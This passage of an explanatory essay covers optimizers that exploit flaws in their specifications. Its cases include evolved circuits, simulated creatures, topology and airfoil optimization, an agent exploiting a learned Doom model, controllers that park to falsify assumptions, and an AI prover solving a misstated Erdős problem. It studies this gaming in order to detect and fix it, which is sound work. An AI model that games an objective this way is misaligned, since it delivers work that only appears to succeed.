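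By the end, they could explain most of the circuit. The length of a pulse leaves part A in one of two slightly different starting states. When the input falls, A begins to oscillate, and parts B and C turn a difference in the first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation into a steady output. A simulation reproduced these later steps. It also accounted for the cells without a connecting path, which all lay on or right beside the wires from A to B and C. The timing of signals on those wires is critical, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

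Thompson and Layzell did not find out what sets A's starting state. They ruled out activity in the circuit, the chip heating itself, and metastability, in which a gate hovers between its two states. They guessed that an unintended capacitance somewhere on the chip slowly charged or discharged during the pulse, but said they could not be sure. Damn Interesting's explanation for the separate cells, "most likely via the subtle magnetic fields", goes beyond this evidence. Thompson had offered electromagnetic coupling as one possibility, and the later work linked the cells to signal delays but did not establish a magnetic cause.

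Thompson and Layzell argued that an engineer can get useful assurance about an evolved circuit without fully explaining it. People usually explain a machine by what each part does, but the circuit may not divide into parts with separate jobs, so Thompson and Layzell preferred to ask precise questions about whether it was fit for use. One was whether it might work for a long time and then suddenly misbehave, as even simple systems with feedback can. Tests lasting a few seconds would not catch this. In this circuit, every high half-cycle of the input forces all the logic into the same fixed state, so an error in the logic cannot build up over hours. They concluded that such failures were highly unlikely.

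This is a good argument, and it gives a kind of assurance that another week of running the circuit would not provide. But it has the same gap as the explanation, because nobody knows what effect records the length of the pulse. That effect must survive the reset, otherwise the circuit could not use it, and nobody can say how it would change as the chip ages without knowing what it is.

### The oscillator that was a radio

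Layzell had meanwhile built a device that was easier to inspect. His evolvable motherboard was a grid of about 1,500 electronic switches with sockets for plug-in components. A computer could connect the components in any combination, and an experimenter could measure any point. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes his attempt to use it to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal, from ten transistors. The target frequency was 25 kHz. Oscillators usually get their timing from a capacitor, and the experiment was meant to produce one without a capacitor.

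A network of transistors is very unlikely to oscillate by chance. In preliminary runs Layzell had rewarded only the frequency and strength of an oscillation, which gave the search nothing to start from, so he added a reward for any output at all, even noise. For a frequency $f$ above 60 Hz, the score was

$$F = a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr),$$

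where $a$ is the strength of the output and $k$ a constant. Both $a$ and $f$ were averages over 20 samples taken within 2 milliseconds. The ratio of the lowest to the highest sampled frequency rewarded a constant pitch. At 60 Hz or below, only $a$ counted, because Layzell wanted to be sure that he was not measuring the 50 Hz hum of the British mains.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but on an oscilloscope the experimenters saw weak signals of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were amplifiers that seemed to be picking up radio waves from PCs elsewhere in the laboratory, and the waves stayed steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score.

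A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks on the motherboard acted as the aerial, and an open switch, with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, provided the input. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone held a hand near the board, which confirmed that they had such an input. The paper reports no test with the PCs switched off, and its conclusion is cautious ("It seems that some circuits had amplified radio signals"). Hackaday's *How To Evolve A Radio* credits the work to a Duke University team, but Bird was at Sussex and Layzell was by then at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in Bristol. Hackaday also leaves out the ten runs that succeeded.

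The specification did not require the circuit to generate the signal itself. Layzell had excluded one outside source, the mains, but a suitable signal from any other source could still score well. It also helped these circuits score well that the score rewarded signal strength regardless of source, and that the sampling time was too short to penalize a wandering frequency. A longer measurement inside a shielded box would probably have ruled them out.

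Such a box would not have dealt with the other dependencies Layzell found. Some earlier circuits stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope, because they had been using it as a path to ground. He could explain this case fully, because a simulation worked once he included the oscilloscope as a resistor. Some of the evolved oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench from the mains. They would start again with the iron on or off, as long as the computer set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspected that an electric charge built up only when the switches were set in that order. When they replaced the transistors in a typical oscillator with nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by up to 30%.

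### Evolving for more than one set of conditions

Human designers face the same variation between components and generally add parts so that their circuits don't depend on it. Layzell gives the example of the BC109, a common transistor whose gain is typically 350 but can be anywhere from 200 to 800. An amplifier designed for a transistor of known gain needs only two external resistors, but would fail with a different BC109. One that works with any BC109 needs about four times as many external components. Evolved circuits may use few components partly because they leave out this protection.

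Thompson planned to solve this by scoring each candidate on about ten chips at the same time, taken from different batches and kept at different temperatures and supply voltages. Layzell thought this was the only practical way, since a single chip can't be heated and cooled by tens of degrees during a one-second evaluation. Gordon and Bentley describe the experiment that followed in their survey *On Evolvable Hardware*. Thompson listed seven things that affected the tone detector: temperature, power supply, manufacturing variation, packaging, electronic surroundings, the load on the output and the position on the chip. He then continued evolving the final population from the earlier experiment on five chips kept at the extremes of these conditions. Some robustness emerged in four out of five cases.

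In a related run he also offered the circuits a 6 MHz clock signal, which they could use or ignore, and the winning circuit used it. A digital simulator reproduced this circuit's behaviour exactly, whereas no simulation had done so for the original tone detector. Thompson's algorithm didn't have to follow the rules of digital design, but a circuit that has to work on several chips at several temperatures gains little from the peculiarities of one chip. The simulation also showed many brief stray signals that a human designer would have avoided, and Thompson suggested that the circuit was digital but had a design that people would not find.

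Variety in the tests does not always have this effect. Gordon and Bentley contrast Thompson's result with Miller and Thomson's attempts to evolve a circuit that multiplies three-bit numbers. Miller and Thomson drew a new random selection of test cases for every generation, but none of their circuits was right for all inputs. A list of test conditions also includes only what its author thought of, and people seldom think of things like soldering irons. Five chips is also a small sample. If a finished circuit worked on five new chips picked at random, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than 45% of such chips.

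Another approach, from Stoica and colleagues, is to score some candidates in each generation on hardware and others in simulation, so a design that works in only one of the two tends to die out. This makes the results portable, but it discards any physical effect the simulator lacks, including those Thompson wanted to explore. Layzell worried that even testing at several temperatures might be too limiting so early in the research.

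### The experiments on modern chips

This line of work largely stopped when Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series, because manufacturers no longer published what each configuration bit did. In 2015 engineers presented a reverse-engineered description of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40, which made the experiments possible again. Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan repeated Thompson's tone experiment on an iCE40 in *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) and evolved a working discriminator. Their method reconfigured the chip more than 130 times as often as earlier approaches.

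In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) tested whether modern chips still differ enough from one another to matter. They loaded the same hand-made, clockless oscillator onto four iCE40 FPGAs of the same model in the same room. Its frequency varied by about 6%, from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz.

Then they evolved an oscillator of their own. The score depended on the number of pulses in one second, and the winning circuit reached the target number. On an oscilloscope, however, its output was a high voltage that dipped at irregular intervals, and its frequency strayed from the target by up to 100 Hz. Whitley and colleagues suspect, among other things, that a one-second count is too short to enforce a steady rhythm.

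They loaded this circuit onto three other chips. Two gave no measurable output, and the third produced a different signal at around 30 kHz. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output dropped to zero, and normal behaviour returned as the chip cooled. After refrigeration at 7 °C, the circuit took several minutes to work again because the chip first had to warm to near its usual operating temperature.

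## Designs that exploit errors in simulators and numerical models

The evolved circuits relied on physical effects that nobody had modelled, but designs optimized in simulation can rely on effects that exist only in the simulator. Every simulator is an approximation, and its developers have usually tested it only on the kinds of designs that people make. Engineers accept the risk because simulation is cheap and fast.

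### Swimmers that gained energy by twitching

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, with small neural networks driving the joints. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, some of his early swimmers reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts very quickly. The twitching gave them free energy because of how the simulator advanced time.

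Sims had first used the Euler method, which moves everything forward in short steps and treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. A weight on a spring shows what goes wrong. Let $x$ be its position, $v$ its velocity, $\omega$ its natural frequency in radians per second and $h$ the length of a step. The method computes

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h\,v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\,\omega^2 x_n .$$

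Per unit of mass, the energy is $E = \tfrac12(v^2+\omega^2x^2)$. A real frictionless spring keeps it constant, but in the simulation the cross terms cancel and leave

$$E_{n+1} = (1+h^2\omega^2)\,E_n .$$

Every step therefore adds energy. With a one-millisecond step, the energy of a weight that swings once a second grows by 4% in one second, which few people would notice on a screen. A weight that swings ten times a second has 51 times its original energy after one second.

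Drag from the water hides the error in ordinary motion. If drag alone would remove energy at a rate of $2\gamma$ per second, each step multiplies the energy by $1-2\gamma h+h^2\omega^2$, so the motion grows only if $h\omega^2 > 2\gamma$. With the same step and $2\gamma = 1$, limbs that swing fewer than about five times a second lose energy as they should, and faster ones gain it, so a programmer who watched only a few slow strokes would not notice the error.

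One standard repair is to compute the new velocity first and use it to update the position. The energy then fluctuates slightly but doesn't grow, as long as $h\omega$ is below 2. After Sims fixed this and similar bugs, his creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed physical laws.

Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells in a simulator that used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, since these are usually more stable. A robot's design therefore affected the accuracy of its own simulation. Some robots evolved to have only a few cells. During the resulting long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected a collision and pushed them out again. If this push works like a spring of stiffness $k$, a cell that reaches depth $d$ without resistance gains $\tfrac12kd^2$ of energy that it did no work to store. A cell moving at speed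 $v$ can sink as far as $vh$ in a step of length $h$, so doubling the step quadruples the maximum energy gained. The robots vibrated and drifted swiftly across the floor. The researchers increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum robot size and changed the rule for setting the time step.

In both cases, anyone who watched the animation could see that something was wrong. Robert Feldt had less obvious evidence of an error in 1997, when he evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. Some solutions produced forces too large for the computer to store, and the values rolled over to zero, like a car's odometer. A force of zero meant no strain on the aircraft or the pilot, so these solutions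 received perfect scores.

A suspicious result can also be correct. Another team searched for ways a simulated six-legged robot could walk, including without its feet ever touching the ground. They thought this was impossible until the search found a solution. The video showed the robot on its back, walking on its elbows. The collection's editors chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often simulated evolution exploits errors.

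### Checkerboards that were too stiff

Structural engineers ran into a similar error in a method that they now use routinely. *Topology optimization* determines where to put material in a part, such as a bracket, and where to leave holes. The computer divides the available space into small elements, often squares, and gives element $e$ a density $\rho_e$ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). It then solves

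$$\text{minimize } f^{\mathsf T}u \quad \text{subject to} \quad K(\rho)\,u = f, \quad \sum_e v_e\rho_e \le V, \quad 0 \le \rho_e \le 1 .$$

Here $f$ is the load, $u$ the displacement it causes, $K(\rho)$ the stiffness matrix, $v_e$ the volume of an element and $V$ the amount of material allowed. The objective $f^{\mathsf T}u$, called compliance, is low when the part deforms little under its load. Few factories can make half-dense metal, so programs usually penalize intermediate densities, for example by setting an element's stiffness to $\rho_e^3$ times that of solid material. A half-dense element then uses half the material of a solid one but has only an eighth of its stiffness.

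The results often had regions in which solid and empty squares alternated like a checkerboard. In the mid-1990s, researchers showed that the numerical model overestimated the stiffness of these regions, which some engineers had taken for a kind of optimal fine structure.

The simplest square element has a node at each corner, and its edges stay straight when it deforms. When a checkerboard of these elements is stretched evenly, each solid square pulls on its four corners, with equal and opposite pulls at opposite corners. Every node inside the board joins two diagonally adjacent solid squares, for example at the upper right corner of one and the lower left corner of the other, so their pulls cancel. The evenly stretched board is therefore already in equilibrium in the model and deforms no further. Half its area behaves like solid material, so the checkerboard has exactly half the stiffness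 of a full sheet.

In a real sheet, the squares would meet only at their corners, which have no width. Any force passing through a corner would severely deform the material around it, so the sheet would have practically no stiffness. Elements with straight edges can't represent that deformation. A real sheet that is half holes and equally stiff in all directions can have at most a quarter of the solid's stiffness, far below the computed figure. In the model, the checkerboard was also four times as stiff as a uniform grey of density one half, so the optimizer favored it.

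The squares in the pattern were always exactly as large as the elements, which suggested that the pattern came from the numerical model. A direct test is to keep the design fixed, divide every square into many smaller elements and compute the stiffness again. The smaller elements can represent the deformation near the corners, so the apparent stiffness falls.

One common repair is to use elements with extra nodes along their edges. The edges can then bend, which removes most of the false stiffness but takes more computing. Another common repair, which takes less computing, is a filter that replaces each density with a weighted average over the neighbourhood before the program computes stiffness. A checkerboard then becomes roughly uniform grey and loses its advantage. Sigmund and Petersson survey these and other remedies in *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization*. They also discuss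 mesh dependence, in which changing the element size leads to a qualitatively different design.

### Plates with ever more ribs

Mesh dependence can come from a problem that has no best solution. Cheng and Olhoff (1981), in *An investigation concerning optimal design of solid elastic plates*, looked for the thickness distribution that makes a plate as stiff as possible with a given amount of material. Their optimized plates had ribs, and each finer mesh gave more and thinner ribs instead of bringing the design closer to a final shape.

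Ribs help because a plate's resistance to bending grows with the cube of its thickness. A plate 2 mm thick has a relative stiffness of $2^3 = 8$. A plate made of parallel strips, with half its area 1 mm thick and half 3 mm thick, uses the same amount of material. Its stiffness is $(1+27)/2 = 14$ along the ribs but only about 1.9 across them, because most of the bending happens in the thin strips. A good design therefore has ribs along the directions in which the plate must resist bending. Replacing wide ribs with several narrow ones often improves the design further, because they support the plate more evenly.

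A simpler problem shows how such improvement can go on forever. Suppose a path covers a horizontal distance of 1, starts and ends at ground level, never goes below it, and always slopes up or down at exactly 45 degrees. We want its average height to be as low as possible. A path with $n$ equal peaks has an average height of $1/(4n)$, so doubling the number of peaks always halves it. Only a flat path could bring the average to zero, and a flat path would break the slope rule, so there is no best path.

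Computed results never show this, because a mesh with a fixed number of elements allows only so many ribs and so always has a best design. The flaw became visible only when somebody changed the mesh and reran the optimization. Re-analysing a finished plate on a finer mesh would not have exposed it, since in the theory the ribs do make the plate stiffer. For a checkerboard, that re-analysis is enough to expose the error. An engineer who sees a strange pattern can use both tests to find out whether the model is wrong or the problem has no solution.

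Ordinary plate theory assumes that a plate's thickness changes over distances that are long compared with the thickness itself, and ribs much narrower than they are tall violate this assumption. The model would have stopped describing a real plate long before the ribs became infinitely thin.

Engineers can repair the problem in two ways. One is to rule out very fine ribs by setting a minimum width or limiting how steeply the thickness may change. A best design then exists, but its ribs are about as fine as the limit permits, so the limit should have a good basis, such as what a workshop can cut. The other is to treat infinitely fine ribbing as a separate material and calculate its average stiffness. This gives the problem a solution, although nobody can manufacture it exactly. The ribbed plates prompted much of the later work on topology optimization, including this second approach.

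### One bump for every test condition

An optimizer can produce a useless design even when the simulator is accurate. In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) started with a wing section he had designed by hand for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus. He used a program to minimize its drag at a single lift coefficient, 1.25. The lift coefficient measures how much lift a wing produces for its size and speed, and it changes when the aircraft flies faster or slower.

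Without further constraints, the wing section became extremely thin and its rear edge took an impossible shape. Drela added limits on thickness, on the angles of the front and rear edges and on the wing's tendency to pitch, but needed several attempts to find a suitable set. He reports that the program, with 40 free parameters, then reduced drag by 13%, though the two drag coefficients he gives imply 16%.

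When he calculated the drag at other lift coefficients, the benefit almost vanished. The more parameters he allowed, the narrower the range in which the new section was better, and outside that range it was worse than his original. On wings this slow, the smooth layer of air next to the surface separates from it, becomes turbulent and reattaches further back, leaving a bubble of slow air underneath that causes drag. The program had added a small bump to the surface that filled this bubble. But the bubble moves when the lift changes, and a bump in the wrong place increases drag.

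Drela next asked for low drag at two lift coefficients, 1.0 and 1.5, and got an airfoil with two bumps. When he specified six lift coefficients, from 0.8 to 1.6, he got six bumps, each positioned to suit one of them. Between those conditions the drag rose again, though much less than before. This airfoil was slightly better than the original over the lower part of the range, but its shape would have been hard to build with the methods used for such aircraft.

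He blamed the specification, since the optimizer had given the demonstrably correct answer to the problem as posed, but an aircraft has to fly at every lift coefficient in its range. As he puts it, "the number of poor airfoils vastly exceeds the number of good airfoils", so a search that ignores performance elsewhere in that range will almost certainly produce a poor one.

His second example, a section for flight near the speed of sound, shows the same problem in a constraint. He had fixed the thickness at only one point along the section. The program kept the thickness at that point but reduced the average thickness of the load-bearing part, which helped to cut drag by 40% but made the section unsuitable for an airliner. Constraining the strain in the structure solved this. The next section had 37% less drag at the one speed specified, but considerably more at lower speeds. After Drela specified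 four speeds, the resulting section looked like an attractive improvement on the original, though it had four faint bumps.

Drela concluded that the number of operating conditions must grow in proportion to the number of design parameters, since additional parameters let the program adjust finer details. This takes a lot of computation, because each condition requires another simulation. Using fewer parameters also avoids the bumps but may exclude the best designs. Either way, the engineer still works by trial and error, but revises the problem statement between trials instead of the wing.

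### Models learned from data

The Daedalus airfoil had small surface errors that carried no penalty in the calculation, and Drela could correct them because he understood the flow equations. Many newer models are fitted to examples and have no such equations to consult. They can be accurate for everything that resembles those examples and wrong elsewhere.

Even a model that people have written and checked can fail in this way. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a model of interatomic forces that the physicists trusted. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, his team replied, "Why did your physics model not catch that edge condition?" The physicists patched the model, but the next result violated another law, and they ended the collaboration.

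In *World Models* (2018), an early case with a learned simulator, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate a scene from the video game Doom in which a player dodges fireballs, then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. Some agents found ways to move that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing. At the model's least random setting, an agent averaged 2,086 in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly less than a player moving at random. Making the model's predictions more random made it harder for an agent to depend on any one false prediction, and an agent trained this way averaged 918 in the model and 1,092 in the game.

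Protein designers have a harder time checking their results, because they have to make the protein. AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Designers can use it in reverse, changing a sequence until the network confidently predicts a shape they want. *Robust deep learning–based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (Dauparas et al., 2022) reports that when researchers put genes for 150 such sequences into bacteria, most of the resulting proteins were insoluble and therefore of little use. The researchers then kept the shapes but generated new sequences with another network, which was trained to choose sequences for given shapes. Of 96 redesigned proteins, 73 were soluble. This suggests that many of the shapes were sound and that the original search had produced poor sequences for them, since solubility was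 never part of the score.

Newer methods try to prevent designs from exploiting a model's errors. *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (Pacesa et al., 2025) describes a method that optimizes proteins to attach to a chosen target. BindCraft also uses AlphaFold2 for the search, but a second network then rewrites the parts of the sequence that don't touch the target. Before a design goes to the laboratory, a version of AlphaFold2 trained only on single proteins must predict the same complex. Between 10 and 100% of the tested designs worked, depending on the target.

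Results across the field have been less impressive. In a 2025 meta-analysis of 3,766 designed binders for 15 targets, Overath and colleagues found that 11.6% worked in the laboratory. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the targets and the standards for success differ. But researchers had considered each design promising enough to make, so a good computed score was still far from sufficient to show that a design would work.

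### Noise, variation and second simulators

Robot designers had deliberately added randomness to simulations long before 2018. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how much noise a simulator needs. They evolved neural networks to steer the Khepera, a round robot less than 6 cm across, and measured how its real motors and sensors behaved. They then ran the simulation with no noise, with the amount they had measured, and with twice that amount. For each setting they evolved five controllers to avoid obstacles and five to find a lamp, loaded all 30 onto the real robot, and judged how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. The average marks out of 10 were as follows.

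| Noise in the simulator | Avoiding obstacles | Finding the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The marks are subjective and each group had only five controllers, but the individual failures explain the pattern. One controller from the noiseless simulator drove around the room by turning exactly 90 degrees every time. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off this route and hit objects on the controller's blind side.

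Too much simulated noise caused a different failure. One lamp-seeking controller used a light sensor on each side of the robot to drive the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors received slightly too little light to register. In the simulator, the doubled noise, which was meant to make the controller robust, occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold at the same moment, and the robot moved forward. The real sensors were less noisy, so the real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

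Jakobi (1997) concluded in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* that the simulator should vary between trials as well as within them. The designer lists the few features of the world that the robot needs for its task and models them roughly. Everything else in the simulator is arbitrary and changes at random from one trial to the next, so a controller that relies on it does well in some trials and badly in others. The modelled features also vary slightly, because no model of them is exact. To score well on average, a controller must therefore ignore the arbitrary features and tolerate errors in the modelled ones.

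Jakobi tried this on a T-shaped maze. A lamp shone from one side of the corridor, and at the junction the Khepera robot had to turn towards the side where the lamp had been. The simulator, about 300 lines of code, contained no junction. After a certain distance, it moved the robot into the middle of a second corridor, facing the wall. A real junction would have an opening behind the robot, but the simulator had a solid wall there, so Jakobi made the sensor readings from that wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. He also varied the width of the corridors, the position of the lamp, and the robot's starting angle and sensor response.

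A typical run simulated more than 17 months of driving in about four hours. Jakobi then tested one of the evolved controllers 60 times in a real maze, and it turned the correct way every time. A third of these trials took place in a corridor 11 cm wide, although the simulated corridors were never narrower than 13 cm. From these results, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the controller fails in less than 5% of such trials.

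This is a strong result from a crude simulator, and the same principle would help with Drela's wing. His operating conditions stayed the same during a run, so the optimizer could fit a bump to each one, which it could not have done if the conditions had kept changing. But the designer has to recognize which features are arbitrary. Jakobi calls this the most difficult part because such features are often by-products of the modelling and easy to miss. With too much variation, no reliable controller evolves.

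Using several simulators introduces variation without anyone having to list it. In *Leveraging multiple simulators for crossing the reality gap*, Boeing and Braunl (2012) evolved controllers in several physics simulators at once, so that each controller had to cope with the differences between them. Those differences served as an estimate of how wrong any one simulator might be. The resulting controllers were transferred directly to a physical robot.

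Researchers can also keep a second simulator out of the search and use it only for testing. In *Sim-to-Sim-to-Real*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, Buitenweg studied small self-driving vehicles using two simulators, the detailed CARLA and the simpler Gym-Duckietown. According to Duckietown's summary, *Sim-to-Sim-to-Real Transfer for Small Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers can train a driving program in CARLA and then test it in Gym-Duckietown to estimate how it will perform on a real road. The estimates were not reliable enough to replace real tests, and training in Gym-Duckietown and testing in CARLA was much less effective.

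The easiest second simulator to obtain is the first one with a smaller time step or a finer mesh. If we halve the step for the weight that swings ten times a second, its energy grows sevenfold in a second instead of 51-fold. A real effect would not depend so heavily on the step, so the change reveals the error even to someone who doesn't know its cause. Buying another company's program can be less useful, because two independently written structural programs that both use four-node squares will make the same error of giving a checkerboard half the stiffness of solid metal.

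## Logical requirements and theorems that do not say what was meant

A computer can determine exactly whether a design or a proof meets a specification in formal logic, because the specification involves no time steps or meshes. But the formula may not mean what its author intended. Hardware engineers ran into this problem decades before AI systems began to prove theorems.

### Requirements that hold because nothing happens

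An arbiter is a circuit that decides which device may use a shared connection. Its designers might require that every request is eventually granted, which they can write in temporal logic as

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\textit{request} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\textit{grant}).$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "now or at some later moment". A *model checker* is a program that examines every possible run of a design and reports whether the formula holds.

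The part in brackets has the form "if A then B", which is false only when A is true and B is false. If a wiring error keeps the request signal permanently off, A is never true, so the requirement holds even for an arbiter that can't grant anything. This is called *vacuous satisfaction*, and engineers can easily overlook it because a model checker gives them a run to inspect only when the requirement fails.

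Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, of IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, reported in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997) that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. These passes gave the engineers no information about the behaviour they wanted to check. The 20% figure is a rule of thumb from practice. In the researchers' experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula, or the engineers' model of the environment, which supplies the circuit's inputs.

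To detect vacuity, a program replaces part of the formula with something more demanding and runs the check again. In the arbiter's requirement, it can replace "eventually a grant" with "false", which gives a formula that holds only if no request ever occurs. If this formula passes, the grant played no part in the original result, because a formula that holds with "false" in that place also holds with anything else there. The program can also replace the request, on the other side of the arrow, with "true", the most demanding option there. The requirement then becomes "grants keep coming whether or not there are requests". Kupferman and Vardi later extended the method to a richer logic in *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* (1999).

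If the more demanding formula fails, the model checker produces a run that violates it. For the arbiter, this is a run in which a request occurs and the arbiter grants it, because the original requirement holds. The engineer can then check whether this example of the requirement being met looks right.

Some warnings are harmless. An arbiter that gives each device a turn triggers a warning because it passes the check even with "true" in place of the request, but it may be exactly what its designers wanted. The method can also miss faults, because a single run with a request is enough to prevent a warning, even if requests never occur in the situations that matter.

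### Controllers that defeat their own assumptions

Engineers can also use *reactive synthesis*, in which a program generates a controller from the specification. No controller can work in every conceivable environment, so the specification lists assumptions about the environment and the guarantees that the controller must provide if those assumptions hold. This is again "if A then B", but now the optimizer can look for ways to make A false.

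Suppose a robot has to carry parcels into a workshop through an automatic door that it can't open itself. For safety, a closed door stays closed while anything stands on the mat in front of it. Once open, it stays open until the robot is through. The specification assumes that the door opens again and again, and in return requires the robot to deliver again and again:

$$\mathbf{GF}\,\textit{open} \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{GF}\,\textit{deliver}.$$

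One controller has the robot wait beside the mat and drive through whenever the door opens. Another parks the robot on the mat forever, so the door never opens, the assumption is false, and the controller meets the specification without delivering any parcels. A synthesis program that only has to satisfy the formula may return either controller.

A vacuity check would catch the parked robot, but it would miss a controller that delivers normally and parks on the mat only under some condition, such as the workshop's shelves filling up. In some runs of that controller, the door keeps opening and the parcels keep arriving, so the requirement does not hold vacuously.

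Engineers can repair the assumption by hand, for example by changing it to "again and again, the door is open or the robot is on the mat". Parking then makes the assumption true, so the robot has to deliver. To find out whether a specification needs such a repair, they can replace all the guarantees with "false" and check whether a controller could still win from any situation that can arise. It could only do so by breaking the assumptions. Klein and Pnueli called specifications without this weakness *well-separated*. In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (2016), Maoz and Ringert examined 79 specifications in a widely used fragment of temporal logic and found that the weakness was common. Their tool also finds a minimal set of assumptions that cause it.

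In *Environmentally-Friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019), Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck changed the synthesis method instead. Their controllers must always leave the environment able to fulfil the assumptions made about it, which rules out parking on the mat even if nobody foresaw that behaviour. By their analysis, the computation grows no faster with the size of the problem than in the usual method. Under either remedy, however, the robot could still spend 23 hours a day on the mat and deliver one parcel in the remaining hour, because "again and again" sets no deadline.

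### Erdős Problem 124

Mathematicians can write theorems and proofs in a *proof assistant* such as Lean, software whose small core program, the *kernel*, checks every step. An accepted proof establishes the formal statement, barring rare errors in Lean itself, but it does not show that the statement expresses the intended theorem. A formal statement that does not is a *misformalization*.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. Problem 124 starts from whole numbers $3 \le d_1 < d_2 < \dots < d_r$, called bases, with

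$$\frac{1}{d_1-1}+\frac{1}{d_2-1}+\dots+\frac{1}{d_r-1}\;\ge\;1 .$$

The question is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once. For example, the bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because $\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac16=1$.

In a 1996 paper, Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li allowed only the powers $d_i^k$ and higher, for any chosen $k \ge 1$, and required that the bases have no common factor. In two 1997 problem collections, Erdős left out the restriction on small powers. Each base then also contributes $d_i^0 = 1$, which makes the problem easy.

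To see why, sort all the powers of all the bases by size and pick one of them, $a$. For a base $d$, let $d^m$ be its smallest power that is at least $a$. The smaller powers of $d$ add up to

$$1+d+\dots+d^{m-1}=\frac{d^m-1}{d-1}\;\ge\;\frac{a-1}{d-1}.$$

Adding this up over all bases and using the condition above, we see that the powers smaller than $a$ sum to at least $a-1$. Now suppose the powers before $a$ on the list can make every number from 0 to their sum $S$. Since $a \le S+1$, adding $a$ extends the range to $S+a$ without a gap. By repeating this step, we reach every positive integer. The general principle is called Brown's criterion.

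Without the 1s, the argument fails. The powers 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on can't make 5, 6 or 8, and for $k=1$ the same estimate guarantees a sum of only $a-4$. The harder question, from 1996, is whether such gaps eventually stop for every suitable set of bases.

Nobody seems to have noticed the easy argument until late November 2025. Alexeev recounts in *Formalization of Erdős problems* that he left Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system for writing Lean proofs, running overnight on several open problems and learned by email the next morning that it had solved Problem 124. Aristotle had proved only the 1997 version. A week later, Alexeev described the 1996 version as apparently still open.

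In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote on 30 November that someone who knew the problem should confirm the formal statement, which seemed to have some issue. About two and a half hours later, Bloom pointed out that there were two versions and that Aristotle had solved the easier one. He admitted that he had never seriously tried to solve it himself and had just put it on the website and moved on. Erdős might have known the easy solution and miswritten the problem in 1997, but Bloom called this pure speculation. He also found it strange that the 1996 paper didn't mention such a short argument, and took this as weak evidence that the argument had been overlooked.

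Buzzard was also right about the formal statement, but its flaw did not come from Erdős. The Lean version contained an unintended extra hypothesis, which makes a theorem weaker because the proof may rely on it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the Google DeepMind collection that supplied the statement, reports that Aristotle's proof succeeded without using the hypothesis; the mistake therefore did no harm. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a later form of the Lean file, states the two versions as separate theorems.

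### Auditing conjectures with AI provers

Google DeepMind released the Formal Conjectures collection publicly in May 2025. It has grown to 7,559 Lean statements, of which 1,642 are open research problems. Contributors have repaired 291 misformalizations, which *Formal Conjectures* sorts into three levels. At the *translation* level, the informal problem was accurate and explicit, but the Lean statement encoded it incorrectly. At the *underspecified* level, the informal text left out something that experts take for granted. At the *source* level, the informal text itself did not match what its author meant.

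| Level | Type of error | Repaired | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 | A misplaced bracket |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 | Overlooking how Lean defines an operation |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 | A wrong quantifier or a dropped hypothesis |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention | 23 | "For large $N$" left unsaid |
| Source | Reporting | 15 | "Exactly" written for "at most" |
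| Source | Mathematical | 1 | A missing upper bound |

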